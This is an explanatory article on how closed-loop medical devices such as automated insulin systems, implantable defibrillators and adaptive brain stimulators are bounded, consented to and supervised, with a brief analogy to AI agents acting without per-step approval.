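# Consent, override and logging in closed-loop medical devices, and what they teach about AI agents

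## How closed-loop devices act and who supervises them

A closed-loop medical device measures something in a person's body, computes a response and delivers it without anyone approving each step. Automated insulin delivery systems adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes. Implantable defibrillators stop dangerous heart rhythms, and adaptive brain stimulators vary the electrical stimulation given to some people with Parkinson's disease. People live with these devices for years, mostly without a clinician watching. The treatments can do harm, since too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness and even a lifesaving defibrillator shock hurts.

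### Sensor, controller and actuator

In its 2023 guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the common design as a sensor that measures some variable in the patient, a control algorithm, and an actuator that delivers a drug or energy. The control algorithm, or controller, compares the reading with a target or threshold that somebody set beforehand and sends an instruction to the actuator. The drug or energy changes the body, the sensor registers the change, and the cycle repeats. This return path through the patient closes the loop. An ordinary infusion pump has no such path and keeps to the rate a nurse entered, whatever happens to the patient.

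The sensor often measures a stand-in for the quantity that matters. In the guidance's example, a device for newborns is meant to control oxygen in the arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so the device relies on a pulse oximeter. Glucose sensors have a similar weakness because they sit in the fluid under the skin, where glucose trails the blood level by 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas.

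Patients also eat, move and take other medicines, and each of these can shift the variable the device is meant to hold steady. Engineers call such events disturbances. A controller can respond to a disturbance only once it shows up in the readings, unless a person announces it in advance.

### Automated insulin delivery

In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. The person has to take insulin as a steady background flow (basal insulin) and as larger single doses for meals or high glucose readings (boluses). An automated system does part of this work with a glucose sensor, a pump and a controller. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* reports that guidelines now favour these systems for delivering insulin to most people with type 1 diabetes and many with type 2.

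The sensor typically sends a reading every five minutes. The controller estimates where glucose is heading and raises, lowers or suspends the basal flow, and many systems also give small correction boluses. A controller that adjusts delivery every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, but the interval varies between products. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes one, CamAPS FX, that adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes, based on a forecast of the next two and a half to four hours. The wearer ordinarily doesn't feel the adjustments, but can notice a number on a screen, an alarm or, later, the symptoms of high or low glucose.

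A person can look at the screen and step in at any time, but the insulin already delivered keeps working. According to *Coming of age*, rapid-acting insulin peaks in the blood after half an hour to two hours and acts for three to five hours. The insulin at work at any moment therefore comes from roughly the last 36 to 60 adjustments. The pump can stop adding insulin, but what is already under the skin can't be removed, only counteracted with sugar or, in an emergency, with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. *Closed loop insulin delivery* treats this slow absorption and long persistence as the main limitation of current systems, ahead of sensor accuracy.

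Carbohydrate from a meal reaches the blood faster than insulin can act on it, so a controller that waits for glucose to rise responds too late. Most current systems are therefore hybrids, in which the user enters the meal and starts an insulin bolus before eating. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that illness or a high-fat meal can also raise the need for insulin above the cap that designers set on automatic delivery, and the user then has to add a correction by hand. The *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* concludes that no true artificial pancreas exists yet, because users still need to give meal boluses.

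Developers are trying to remove the need for users to announce meals. A new framework from Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes research organisation, requires fully closed-loop systems to work without mandatory announcements of meals or exercise (Isaacs, 2026, in *Diabetes Dialogue*). Systems that use neural networks are already in phase 3 trials. Some users of open-source software have stopped announcing meals, but *Fully closed-loop systems* describes this as far short of complete automation, because the controller still depends on unbroken sensor data, a stable link to the pump and an intact infusion site. If the trials succeed, the meal bolus, the one dose that users now routinely approve, will become optional.

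### Implantable defibrillators

An implantable defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart continuously and may go years without delivering treatment. It is designed to treat two rhythms of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In ventricular tachycardia, they beat dangerously fast but in an organised way. In ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and effective pumping stops within seconds, as *Ventricular fibrillation dynamics reveal regional asymmetry in resilience to cardiac arrest* describes.

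*Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* (Zanker, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), written by employees of the manufacturer, describes how an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) responds to a fast heart rhythm. The device senses each heartbeat, detects a fast rhythm, determines whether it needs treatment, delivers therapy if it does, and stores a history of the episode. Therapy for tachycardia usually starts with rapid pacing, a short burst of small pulses that can interrupt the rhythm. If pacing fails, or if the rhythm is fibrillation, the device charges its capacitors and delivers a shock. Some models also pace while they charge. *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* cites a 69% success rate for this technique in suitable episodes, and each success spares the patient a painful shock.

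Doctors program an implantable defibrillator (ICD) to wait before treating, so that it does not treat rhythms that would have stopped on their own. In *Comparable Efficacy in Ischemic and Non-Ischemic ICD Recipients*, the delay ranged from 60 seconds for the slowest rhythms treated to 2.5 seconds for the fastest. Charging adds more time. *Post-induction residual time* (Lopez, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026) examined ten patients whose ICDs sit entirely under the skin, with no lead inside the heart. One episode of fibrillation that doctors induced to test the implant lasted 21.6 seconds. Spontaneous episodes were about three seconds shorter on average than induced ones. Ten patients are too few for a precise figure, but they are enough to show the order of magnitude.

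Patients lose consciousness on about the same timescale. Brain activity declines about 8 seconds after the heart stops pumping, and its electrical trace goes flat after 15 to 18 seconds, according to research collected in a commentary on *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling*. *Timing of syncope in ictal asystole* examined 38 epileptic seizures during which the heart paused, and patients fainted in every pause of ten seconds or longer. A pause is a different event from fibrillation, but both cut off the brain's blood supply. Treatment can't wait for the patient to wake up, because untreated fibrillation can cause severe and usually irreversible brain damage after three minutes (Dib, Martins and Flécher, 2023, *Ventricular Fibrillation Is a Sign of Life*).

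Patients may know little about what their device has done. *Synergistic application of cardiac sympathetic decentralization and comprehensive psychiatric treatment* describes a 23-year-old woman who felt lightheaded while sitting and lost consciousness. Her ICD shocked her three times, and she remembered none of the shocks. When doctors read the device's memory, they found that it had shocked her in her sleep several days earlier. They also found that rapid pacing while the device charged had worsened her rhythm, turning an organised tachycardia into fibrillation that the shock then had to end.

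Other patients are fully awake when the shock comes. A tachycardia that leaves some blood flowing may not cause fainting, and an ICD can also misclassify a harmless rhythm and deliver an unnecessary shock. An awake patient still has no practical way to refuse in the seconds available. The shock lasts a few thousandths of a second, and the pain it causes cannot be undone.

### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

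Deep brain stimulation eases the slowness, stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease through electrodes implanted in the brain. A conventional stimulator runs at a fixed strength until somebody changes the setting. In February 2025 the FDA approved an adaptive mode for Medtronic stimulators, and the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) describes how it works.

The system picks up local field potentials, the combined electrical rhythm of many neurons around the electrode. Software measures the strength of this rhythm between 8 and 30 cycles per second and compares it with thresholds the clinician chose for that patient. In the mode with two thresholds, stimulation rises when the signal exceeds the upper one, falls when the signal drops below the lower one, and otherwise stays the same. A second mode uses a single threshold and by default changes stimulation faster, raising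 it when the signal is above the threshold and lowering it when the signal is below. In both modes the clinician sets the weakest and strongest stimulation the controller may use.

The clinician also chooses how quickly stimulation changes, from a quarter of a second to 30 minutes for a full ramp. The fastest change is complete before a person could react, while the slowest leaves ample time, though the patient may not know it is happening. Patients cannot feel the brain signal, but they may notice their symptoms easing or returning. The FDA also lists a brief jolting or shocking sensation as a possible side effect of both adaptive and conventional stimulation.

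Reversal is easier than with the other two devices. A patient can pause the adaptive mode with a handheld programmer, and stimulation returns to a fixed level that the clinician set earlier. The current does not stay in the body as insulin does. However, the same list includes changes in mood and behaviour, such as irritability or disinhibition, that may be transient or permanent. A patient whose mood has shifted may also be less able to notice the shift, which makes it harder for the patient to supervise this device.

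### Why nobody can approve each action

| Device | Pace of action | What the patient perceives | Time to intervene | Can the action be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | An adjustment about every 5 minutes | Usually nothing at the time | Minutes to hours, for future doses only | No; sugar or glucagon can counteract it |
| Implantable defibrillator | Seconds to about a minute after a fast rhythm starts | A painful shock, or nothing if unconscious | Effectively none | No |
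| Adaptive brain stimulation | Ramps of a quarter of a second to 30 minutes | Often only a change in symptoms | None to many minutes, depending on the ramp | The current, yes; its effects, not always |

A slower therapy is not always easier to reverse. Insulin is the slowest of the three therapies and among the hardest to reverse, while a change in brain stimulation can be very fast and still easy to reverse. The usefulness of a stop button therefore depends on the device. It ends a brain stimulator's adaptive changes at once, but on an insulin pump it affects only the insulin not yet delivered. A patient with a defibrillator could not press it during fibrillation.

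Requiring a person to approve each action would fail for a different reason with each device. An insulin system would make 288 requests a day, about a third of them during sleep and most of them for adjustments too small to be worth considering. A patient who needs a defibrillator shock is often unconscious, and could die while someone else was found to approve it. A brain stimulation request would mean almost nothing to the patient, since it would concern a small change in current in response to a signal the patient cannot perceive. The FDA lists therapy that is needed too fast for manual control and relief from constant small readjustments among the benefits of closed-loop devices, and requiring approval every time would remove both.

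People who watch a closed-loop device continuously can still miss problems. The FDA warns that automation can turn an active user into a passive one, who checks the device less often, trusts its output without verifying it and gradually loses the skill to take over. A loop that works well can also hide a patient's decline. If a controller keeps blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, the pressure alarm stays silent, and staff may miss a decline that they would have caught if they had been adjusting the dose themselves.

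People therefore have to make their decisions at other times, so designers must limit what the controller may deliver and obtain standing consent, which is consent given in advance to a whole class of later actions. They must also provide an override that lets a person change, pause or stop what the controller is doing. Finally, they must keep a record, because the stored data may be the only way anyone learns what happened, as with the woman shocked in her sleep.

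### Who supervises

The patient is the principal, the person on whose behalf the device acts, but how much the patient has to do depends on the device. Someone with an insulin system enters meals, replaces sensors and watches for failed infusion sites. Someone with a brain stimulator can adjust it within a range the clinician has set. Someone with a defibrillator has almost nothing to do from day to day.

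Clinicians choose the settings and are then usually absent when the device acts. For defibrillators, they can consult *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020), which translates recommendations from international heart rhythm societies into settings for each manufacturer's models. The treating physician is still meant to use their own judgement and decide together with the patient. Stiles and colleagues also point out that clinicians hear a biased account of how well settings work, because a device's failure to treat a deadly rhythm leaves a detailed record, while a patient spared an unnecessary shock by good settings never finds out. They conclude that large trials and registries should guide programming more than individual reports.

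Manufacturers write the controller, decide which settings others can change, and continue to influence the device after it is implanted. Medtronic had built the adaptive software into its stimulators and left it disabled, so once the FDA approved it, clinicians could switch it on in devices that patients already had, without further surgery. Manufacturers also know about hazards that a patient or clinician could hardly discover alone. In a patient with two stimulators, one device could pick up the other's pulses and respond to them instead of the brain's signal. Medtronic therefore tells clinicians in its labelling not to use the adaptive mode in anyone with more than one implanted stimulator.

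Family members often help supervise these devices without any formal role. Parents run the insulin pumps of small children, and a spouse may be the only witness to a shock from an implanted defibrillator. For deep brain stimulation, the FDA says that patients who cannot operate the handheld control should not receive the implant unless someone can help them.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through many actions, such as running code or sending messages. The user usually states the goal and grants some permissions at the start, and the agent then works without asking about every step. This can put the user in much the same position as the wearer of an insulin pump. The agent may act faster than anyone can read its actions, it may keep working overnight, and judging a single action may take technical knowledge that the user lacks. Some actions, such as editing a file that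 has a backup, are easy to reverse, but a message is hard to take back once the recipient has read it.

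## Setting the limits within which the device may act

Designers build some of a closed-loop device's delivery limits into its software, and clinicians or users set others before it runs. The target is the value the controller steers towards, while a limit caps how much it may deliver to get there, even if it calculates that more is needed.

### Kinds of limit

The simplest constraints in the FDA's 2023 guidance are upper and lower limits on the drug or energy delivered. The lower limit can matter as much as the upper. For example, a machine that supplies oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver a mixture with less than 21% oxygen, about the share in ordinary air, whatever its controller computes.

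An upper limit on the delivery rate does not limit the total. A pump capped at 2 units of insulin an hour can still deliver 8 units in four hours, and much of that insulin would be working at once. The FDA therefore also suggests limiting the total delivered over time, including the part the body has not yet responded to. A controller that ignored this part would keep adding insulin in response to a high glucose reading, even when earlier doses were about to lower it.

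The guidance also covers how fast the therapy may change and how far the measured variable may overshoot its target. A therapy that changes too abruptly can start to swing back and forth. Manufacturers can test such limits by checking that the device performs safely across all combinations of the settings a user may choose, since two settings that are each reasonable alone may be unsafe together.

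A device should signal when it reaches a limit. The FDA's example is a pump that has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without bringing the patient's reading to the target. The limit may be too low for that patient, or the drug may not be getting into the body, and only a person can find out which. This guidance is not binding and only partly covers implants, so for defibrillators and brain stimulators it is mainly useful for sorting the limits that manufacturers already use.

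### Targets and caps in insulin systems

A July 2026 comparison by ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators, describes how five current insulin systems set their doses. Glucose is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and readings below 70 count as low.

| System | Target glucose (mg/dL) | Bounds on automatic insulin |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 | Built-in maximum and minimum delivery; correction boluses only above 120, at most every 5 minutes |
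| Omnipod 5 | 110 to 150 in steps of 10, and 100 in the US | Basal up to 400% of a rate the system calculates; no automatic boluses |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | A standard range of 112.5 to 160 | Correction boluses at most once an hour, and only if the forecast exceeds 180 |
| twiist | The middle of a range chosen between 87 and 180 | Basal up to a maximum programmed into the pump; no automatic boluses |
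| iLet | 110, 120 or 130 | No programmable cap; correction boluses only above the target, at most every 5 minutes |

The caps on Omnipod 5 and twiist differ in how they change over time. Omnipod 5 calculates its own basal rate from the insulin the person has been using and updates it at each pump change. If that rate is 0.8 units an hour, the cap is 3.2 units an hour, and if the system later revises the rate to 1.0, the cap rises to 4.0 without anyone deciding to raise it. On twiist, ADCES recommends a maximum of five times the person's highest programmed basal rate. For someone whose highest rate is 0.8 units an hour, this is also 4.0, but it stays there until a person changes it. A cap that follows the controller's own estimate adapts to a growing child or a change in weight, but it protects less well than a fixed cap if the estimate is wrong.

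Some settings loosen a limit without appearing to. On the MiniMed 780G, the clinician or user can adjust the active insulin time, which is how long the system counts a dose as still working. ADCES notes that a setting of two hours produces the most aggressive delivery. Rapid-acting insulin works for three to five hours, so at this setting the system stops counting some insulin that is still lowering glucose, which loosens the limit on how much more it can give. The setting can suit people who need stronger corrections.

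The iLet leaves clinicians the least to decide. The only insulin settings entered into the pump are the user's weight and the target, and the system adapts its doses from there. This removes the risk of a badly chosen basal rate or cap, but the clinician who prescribes the device must accept the manufacturer's limits. Several systems also have temporary targets for exercise or sleep, which users switch on themselves.

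### Thresholds and current limits in brain stimulation

The adaptive stimulator's limits are easier to follow, because electric current does not build up in the body and so there is no need to limit the total. According to the FDA's approval summary, the clinician can set each of the two current limits from 0 to 25.5 milliamps (mA), and must choose levels that are safe for the individual patient. The signal thresholds can be set from 0.55 to 400 microvolts. The onset duration is how long the signal must stay beyond a threshold before the current starts to change. It can be up to 6 minutes in dual-threshold mode and up to 30 seconds in single-threshold mode.

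Suppose a clinician chooses limits of 2.0 and 3.0 mA, an onset duration of one minute, and a ten-minute ramp between the limits. The device is in dual-threshold mode and the current is 2.5 mA.

1. While the brain signal stays between the two thresholds, the current remains at 2.5 mA.
2. The signal rises above the upper threshold and stays there for a minute. The current begins to climb by 0.1 mA a minute.
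3. If the signal drops back between the thresholds three minutes later, the current holds at 2.8 mA.
4. If the signal stays high instead, the current reaches 3.0 mA after five minutes and stops there, however strong the signal becomes.
5. The current comes down only after the signal has spent a minute below the lower threshold, and it never goes below 2.0 mA.

Single-threshold mode has no middle band in which the current holds steady, so the current is always either changing or at one of its two limits. With a ramp of a second or less, the device would effectively switch between 2.0 and 3.0 mA.

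The limits on current protect the patient even if the device misreads the brain's signals. Electrical interference that looked like a strong signal could hold the current at 3.0 mA, which the clinician has already judged safe for this patient. An error in the other direction could leave the patient at 2.0 mA, stiff and slow but still receiving some treatment. This protection depends almost entirely on the clinician's choice of limits, because the hardware allows a far wider range than the one in the example.

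Finding good settings takes time. In the 85-patient trial that supported approval, clinicians had up to two months to adjust the thresholds, ramps and current limits while patients used the adaptive mode both at home and in the clinic. Patients also compared each mode with their usual continuous stimulation, and they went on to the month-long evaluation only in the modes they judged acceptable.

### Rate zones and delays in defibrillators

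For a defibrillator, the important limits are on when it may act, because limiting the strength of a shock could leave it too weak to end the rhythm. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains the basic rule that the heart rate must exceed a programmed rate for a programmed duration before the device treats it. Clinicians usually divide fast heart rates into zones, each with its own delay and therapy. They can also set a zone to monitor only, so that the device records a rhythm in that range but does not treat it.

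A higher rate threshold excludes many fast rhythms that start in the heart's upper chambers, including the normal response to exercise. A device can mistake these rhythms for ventricular tachycardia and treat them, which is called inappropriate therapy. A longer delay excludes real ventricular tachycardias that soon stop by themselves.

Some devices count heartbeats rather than seconds before they act. The ADVANCE III trial compared a standard rule, which required 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats to be fast, with a longer rule of 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute each interval lasts 0.3 seconds, so an unbroken run of fast beats would meet the standard rule after 5.4 seconds and the longer one after 9. Patients whose devices used the longer rule had fewer inappropriate shocks and did not faint more often.

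*Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* describes the older view that devices had to detect tachycardia quickly, and at fairly low heart rates, to prevent sudden death. Clinicians knew that this produced more inappropriate shocks but accepted them for the sake of protection.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that view in the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ways of programming an ICD. All the patients had received the implant as a precaution because they were at high risk of a dangerous rhythm.

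| Group | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | Record only | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

Both restrictive programs greatly reduced inappropriate therapy. In the high-rate group, a patient's risk of a first inappropriate therapy at any given time was about a fifth of that under conventional programming (hazard ratio 0.21), and the risk of death from any cause was 55% lower. Deaths also fell in the delayed group, but by less, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

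The devices also delivered fewer appropriate therapies, meaning treatments of real ventricular tachycardia, without harming patients. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the results, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), interprets this as a sign that many of the slower tachycardias end by themselves. A later analysis of the trial supports this interpretation. It found that many rhythms stopped during the longer delay, while the device still treated those that persisted, with no increase in fainting or death (reported in De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, 2026).

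The result for inappropriate therapy is stronger than the one for mortality, because Moss and colleagues designed the trial to measure inappropriate therapy and deaths were a secondary outcome. The American College of Cardiology called the findings hypothesis-generating. The manufacturer Boston Scientific paid for the trial. The trial did not establish why fewer patients died. The College suspected that rapid pacing played a part, and questioned whether every patient needed it. Pacing can do damage, as it did to the woman whose organised tachycardia turned into fibrillation, although patients seldom feel it and doctors had regarded it as almost harmless.

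Restrictive settings can make a device miss important arrhythmias. Stuart's news report on the trial, *AHA*, quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff accepted this and still advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He argued that patients as a group would live longer and suffer less. A patient whose arrhythmia the device misses is harmed by a policy that benefits others, and nobody can identify that patient in advance.

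### Later evidence on the same settings

PREPARE, an earlier study described by De Sensi and colleagues, also found that longer detection and less aggressive settings reduced shocks, with the share of patients shocked in the first year falling from 17% to 9%. In ADVANCE III, the longer detection rule reduced the rate of all ICD therapies by 37%. A meta-analysis of four studies with nearly 5,000 patients, summarised by Physician's Weekly, found that longer detection times reduced deaths and both appropriate and inappropriate shocks.

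Doctors have reported similar benefits in children. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a population study covering 14 years, found that 22% of patients had received an inappropriate shock. These shocks fell quickly after doctors lengthened the detection time and raised the threshold for fibrillation, first to 220–230 beats a minute and later to 230–250. The devices still treated life-threatening rhythms. Because the study compared earlier and later practice, other improvements in care may have contributed to the fall.

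Raising the threshold helps some devices more than others. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber* reanalysed the OPTION trial to find which shocks would have remained if devices had acted only at rates of 200 or more, instead of 170 or more. Significantly fewer patients with single-chamber devices would have had an inappropriate shock, but the change made no difference with dual-chamber devices, which also sense the upper chambers. One plausible explanation is that a device with better information about where a rhythm starts has less need of a crude cut-off. The analysis was retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned the thresholds.

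*Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients* (Schuger, Joung and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 2,595 patients whose devices had modern detection settings. The trial randomly assigned them to receive either one burst of pacing before any shock or shocks alone. Over an average of 38 months, 129 patients in the pacing group and 178 in the shock-only group had at least one shock. Pacing thus still delays the first shock in devices that already wait longer before treating. The total shock rate did not differ significantly between the groups, at 12.3 per 100 patient-years with pacing and 14.9 without.

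Patients have also come to harm under the restrictive settings. Stiles and colleagues acknowledge reports of adverse outcomes in patients whose ICDs followed the 2015 expert recommendations, and they revised the settings in 2019 to make such events less likely. Part of the difficulty is that researchers tested the programs on particular manufacturers' devices. The experts had to approximate those programs on other devices that detect rhythms differently, and researchers had not formally tested all the approximations.

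Many patients still have the older settings. Saleh, Arnold and colleagues, in *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, examined 1,815 European patients who received an ICD between 2018 and 2022, six years or more after MADIT-RIT. In 68.7% of them the device did not meet the restrictive standard, and in about a third it could treat rhythms of 180 beats a minute or slower.

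Default settings appear to have changed practice more than expert advice did. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues reported on 4,021 Italian patients with Boston Scientific devices in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (2026). Experts had recommended high-rate programming since 2015, but only 0.3% of devices met all the criteria for it before the company changed its factory settings in June 2020. By 2023 the share was 15%. The share with one component, a slowest tachycardia zone set to record only, rose from 18% to 88%. Clinicians rarely revised the settings later, and the share of devices meeting all the criteria rose only from 4% to 5% between the first check and the latest transmission.

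Patients with high-rate settings in the Italian study had about half the risk of a first shock, but Perrotta and colleagues could not tell appropriate shocks from inappropriate ones and had no data on deaths or fainting. Clinicians may also have chosen lower thresholds for patients who had already survived a dangerous rhythm and were more likely to need a shock.

### A simple controller that bounds a complex one

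Designers can analyse most of today's insulin controllers because they use established control methods. A neural network may forecast glucose better, but nobody can fully trace how it reaches a dose. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin system that lets designers use such a network without having to trust it. A much simpler controller calculates its own dose and limits how far the network's dose can depart from it.

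Every five minutes, GlucOS passes recent sensor readings and insulin doses to both programs. The neural network, called the predictive model, anticipates meals and can deliver insulin before glucose rises. The simple controller, called the reactive safe model, considers only current glucose and insulin that has not yet acted, much as people do when they calculate a dose by hand. Each program proposes a basal rate. GlucOS then compares the two programs' doses over the past three hours to calculate how much extra insulin the predictive model has added. If the excess is within the limit, the pump follows the predictive model. Otherwise, GlucOS reduces the predictive model's proposed rate to stay within the limit.

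The allowance is three hours' worth of the person's background insulin. For someone who needs 0.8 units an hour, it is:

0.8 units an hour × 3 hours = 2.4 units

Suppose the predictive model has already exceeded the safe model by 2.0 units and now computes a rate of 2.0 units an hour, while the safe model computes 0.8. The difference of 1.2 units an hour adds 0.1 units to the excess every five minutes. The remaining allowance of 0.4 units lasts 20 minutes, unless some of the earlier excess drops out of the three-hour window first. After that, the excess cannot grow.

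The bound rests on the premise that, over a long enough period, all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same total amount of insulin. Food largely determines how much a person needs, so correct algorithms can differ only in timing. A predictive model that runs 2.4 units ahead has therefore delivered insulin the person would have needed later anyway. If the predicted meal arrives, the early insulin covers it. If no meal comes, the pump can withhold the background supply for three hours while the glucose the body keeps releasing uses up the surplus.

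The bound limits the harm from a wrong prediction but cannot rule it out. Suppose a person's glucose starts at 120 mg/dL and falls by 40 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. An unneeded 2.4 units would lower it by 96 mg/dL if nothing offset them, which would leave it dangerously low. Holding back later insulin offsets the surplus only gradually, and Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction might still cause low glucose. The bound also gives little protection against a faulty sensor, because both programs use the same readings.

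The premise becomes less reliable when something other than food changes the need for insulin. During exercise, the body uses glucose without needing insulin for it. GlucOS therefore has a separate check, which stops delivery if glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than the system predicts. In 90 days of data from one user, the system detected a mismatch 9% of the time. The researchers reviewed one week with the user and found five episodes of half an hour or longer, all caused by exercise.

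Venugopalan and colleagues used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, on the critical parts of the dosing software. The core dosing function has only 25 lines, compared with 1,192 in a widely used open-source system. The work uncovered nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms. They were in parts that had seemed less critical, such as user settings, and interacted subtly with the core. Such a proof shows that the code enforces the bound as specified, but whether three hours of insulin is a safe allowance is a medical question.

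In simulations with 21 virtual patients, the researchers replaced the predictive model with one that deliberately overdosed. The patients spent no time in the healthy blood glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL without the bound, and 78% of their time there with it. Under correct dosing and no bound, they spent 88% of their time in range. With a good predictive model, the bound reduced virtual adults' time in range only slightly, from 93.5% to 92.9%, while the safe model alone achieved 88.3%.

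Seven people with type 1 diabetes used GlucOS, but only one let it control a pump. In the one reported week of predictive dosing, this user spent 97.2% of the time in range, up from 96.3% with the safe model alone, and had no low glucose. The pump followed the predictive model 39.9% of the time and the safe model 27.1%, and the two models gave the same command for the remaining 33.0%. The software never dosed insulin for the other six people, who used only its warnings of approaching low glucose. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months, a result that concerns the value of the warnings rather than the dosing.

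## Obtaining consent to actions that no one approves one by one

Delivery limits restrict what a controller can do, but someone still has to consent to the treatment. The patient usually does this once, before the device starts, and the device then acts thousands of times without further approval. The patient therefore needs to learn beforehand whatever they would want to know about those actions.

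### What standing consent has to cover

Patients first need to know what the device will do without asking them. An ICD, for example, may shock them while they are awake. The explanation should include the delivery limits, because these define what the patient is agreeing to. Someone whose insulin system is allowed to give correction boluses has agreed to more than someone whose system can only adjust the basal rate.

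Patients also need to know how the device can go wrong, and how often. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016) reports that in observational studies, up to 13% of ICD patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm misclassified a rhythm. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022) requires manufacturers of insulin controllers to describe the device's safety in its labelling, for example by reporting how often severe low glucose occurred in the clinical study.

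The explanation should include who can stop the device and what they need in order to do so. A patient can pause adaptive brain stimulation at home, but lasting deactivation of an ICD usually requires a specialist with programming equipment.

Patients should learn what the device records and who receives the data. Many ICDs send data to the clinic from the patient's home, but in a survey of 1,809 European ICD recipients, 6% did not know whether their clinic monitored their device remotely (Januszkiewicz, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023, *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators in Poland Compared with other European Countries*).

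Finally, consent has to cover the end of support, because the implant stays in the body after its battery runs down, the manufacturer discontinues the model or the research trial closes.

### Whether consent makes anyone accountable

Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that informed consent and the right to refuse are central to keeping closed-loop devices accountable. Their main example is a brain implant for epilepsy, which engineers could design in two ways. One version detects a coming seizure and stimulates the brain without telling the patient. The other shows the patient a traffic light that turns from green to red as the risk rises, so that the patient can get off a bicycle or come down from a ladder.

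A patient who sees a red warning light and keeps cycling may be responsible for the accident that follows. Without the light, the patient cannot be blamed for what happens during a particular seizure and bears only the responsibility that comes with agreeing to the implant. ICD patients are always in this position because they have no say over individual shocks.

If the implant misses a seizure and somebody is hurt, a court might assign responsibility to the patient, the programmer, the manufacturer or the regulator that authorised the device. Kellmeyer and colleagues fear that responsibility could be divided so widely that nobody can be held to account. They consider this problem more serious when a controller learns from data, because its engineers can no longer fully predict what it will do.

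Consent matters here because that is when the patient accepts the risks. Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that if doctors withhold information that a patient could have used to decide, the patient has not consented to what the device then does, and its continued use is no longer morally justified. They add that a patient who keeps interacting with the device may in effect keep renewing consent.

This is a good argument for informing patients, but it does less to close the accountability gap. Consent can show that a patient accepted some risk of an unnecessary shock, but not whether a particular shock resulted from bad programming, a faulty lead or a poor algorithm. A signed form might move blame towards the patient, who had the least control. In addition to consent, Kellmeyer and colleagues want human oversight at key decision points and a new legal framework, and they question whether traditional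 informed consent is adequate when a person and a device share decisions.

Consent can still serve a more limited purpose by establishing what the patient was led to expect. Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that the ICD will record rhythms below 200 beats a minute but not treat them, and it later delivers a shock at 180. The device has gone beyond what the patient accepted, and an investigator can ask who set it that way. This works only if the clinic wrote down what it told the patient.

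Keeping the patient informed minute by minute can also be disruptive. In interviews cited by Kellmeyer and colleagues, epilepsy patients' acceptance of a closed-loop system depended on whether it disrupted their daily routines. Some people may therefore prefer a device that doesn't interrupt them, and they can choose this in advance. Their consent means little unless they can also refuse. Up to one in six people who qualify for an ICD refuse it, according to *Enhancing patient acceptance of ICD implantation through structured shared decision making*.

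### What people with defibrillators understood

The European survey is the broadest source on what patients knew. It ran in ten countries between April and July 2021, and respondents had received their first ICD a median of five years earlier. The 2023 analysis compares 410 patients in Poland with 1,399 elsewhere.

| | Poland | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Felt well informed before implantation | 78.1% | 69.6% |
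| Took an active part in the decision | 49.5% | 54.0% |
| Were told beforehand that the ICD could be deactivated at the end of life | 31.4% | 23.5% |
| Knew this at the time of the survey | 38.9% | 52.5% |
| Understood why deactivation might help | 42.3% | 58.4% |

Across the whole sample, about 72% of patients felt well informed, but only about 25% said anyone had told them before the operation that doctors could later deactivate the device. Feeling well informed is a poor test of consent, because patients can't tell that they lack information they don't know exists. Patients outside Poland had heard less about deactivation before the operation but knew more about it years later, so many of them must have learned about it after consenting. More than 90% in both groups wanted to take part in any decision about deactivation.

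The survey has two obvious weaknesses. The respondents volunteered, so they may have been more interested in their devices than most patients are. They also had to remember conversations from years before, and Januszkiewicz and colleagues could not check whether a doctor had failed to explain something or the patient had forgotten it.

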